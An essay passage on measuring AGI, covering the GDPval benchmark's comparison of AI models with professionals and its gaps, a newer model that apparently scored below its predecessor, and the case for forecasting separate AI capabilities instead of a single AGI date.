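OpenAI has come close to running the laboratory test that Narayanan and Kapoor consider absurd. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) compared AI models with professionals on 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. They started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US output, then chose the highest-earning of the mostly digital occupations in each. The task writers averaged 14 years' experience, and a typical task took an expert seven hours.

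For a public subset of 220 tasks, other professionals compared a model's work with an expert's without being told which was which. Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven models in the study, matched or beat the expert 47.6 percent of the time. Pairs of human graders agreed with each other only 71 percent of the time, so the results depend a fair amount on taste. The harness problem appears here as well, since a prompt that told GPT-5 to check its work and look at its own slides raised its win rate by five percentage points.

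GDPval still leaves out much of what the Charter's definition mentions:

- "Most economically valuable work" would include physical jobs, which the test excludes. Its 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year. If American wages come to roughly $10 trillion, a model that beat every expert on every task would have covered less than a third.
- "Highly autonomous" systems would have to find out what needs doing. GDPval puts the full context in the prompt and accepts one answer, and models did worse when the researchers gave them less context.
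- "Outperform" is stricter than the 47.6 percent figure, which counts ties.

The tasks also exclude work that depends on talking to colleagues, using a company's own software or knowing things nobody has written down. These are large parts of most office jobs, so a high score would show that a model can produce good documents, but not that it can hold an office job.

*Joules-to-GDP* (October 2026) fills a few of the gaps with GDPWorks, a set of 83 tasks from 36 occupations that GDPval lacks, such as environmental scientists and purchasing managers. The median task takes an expert 4 hours and comes with six reference files, compared with 2.3 hours and one file in GDPval's public subset. The paper's own results don't yet use GDPWorks.

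OpenAI published no GDPval score for Astra. The Next Web reports that, in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, Astra scored about 80 Elo points lower than the model it replaced on a benchmark weighted by economic value. That would mean graders preferred the older model's work about 61 percent of the time. The same firm found a gain of similar size on long office tasks, so Astra wasn't worse at work in general. Still, a model can launch with talk of an "AGI era" and do worse than its predecessor on one of the measures closest to the company's definition of AGI.

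### Would separate questions work better?

If AGI is several things that could arrive decades apart, forecasters could ask about each one separately. *A Definition of AGI* already lists candidates and says they could come before or after AGI. They include an AI that can engineer a pandemic, one that can attack a power grid, one that can carry out all of AI research without human help, and one that does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people.

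Each of these would be more useful to somebody than a date for AGI. A health ministry needs to know about the first, for example, and a trade union about the last. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are sceptical about AGI as a milestone, still want early warning of AI that improves itself, which they note definitions of AGI don't capture. Separate questions would also limit the damage from a bad proxy. If nobody has a robot assemble the model Ferrari, the question about robots would stay open, but the ones about office work and conversation could still resolve.

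Writers would still have to define every item on the list, and some would be as hard to define as AGI. A company could claim that its model did "all" of its research even though people chose the projects and paid for the computers. A list written today will also miss things, just as Anthony's four tests of 2020 left out writing software, which became one of the most valuable uses of language models.

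Fewer people would probably forecast on narrow questions. About 1,800 people have forecast on Anthony's bundle, but in 2025 only 61 had forecast on the question about *Montezuma's Revenge* alone, and 91 on the one about MMLU. A famous question attracts forecasters and journalists who wouldn't look for a narrow one.

The most important loss from forecasting capabilities separately is information about whether they will arrive together. Suppose forecasters give each of five capabilities a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2030. They might think that either all five will arrive or none will, with equal probability. Or they might be certain that two or three will arrive but not know which. Governments would prepare very differently for these two futures, but the five forecasts would be the same in both cases. A question about general ability is at least an attempt to distinguish them.

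Forecasting sites could recover most of this by adding one question on how many of the five will have arrived by 2030 and another on whether a single system will have all of them. It would probably also help to keep a question settled by expert judgment, which can cover capabilities nobody thought to list. If the same people answered all of these questions, readers would know that differences between the dates came from the wording and not from who was forecasting.
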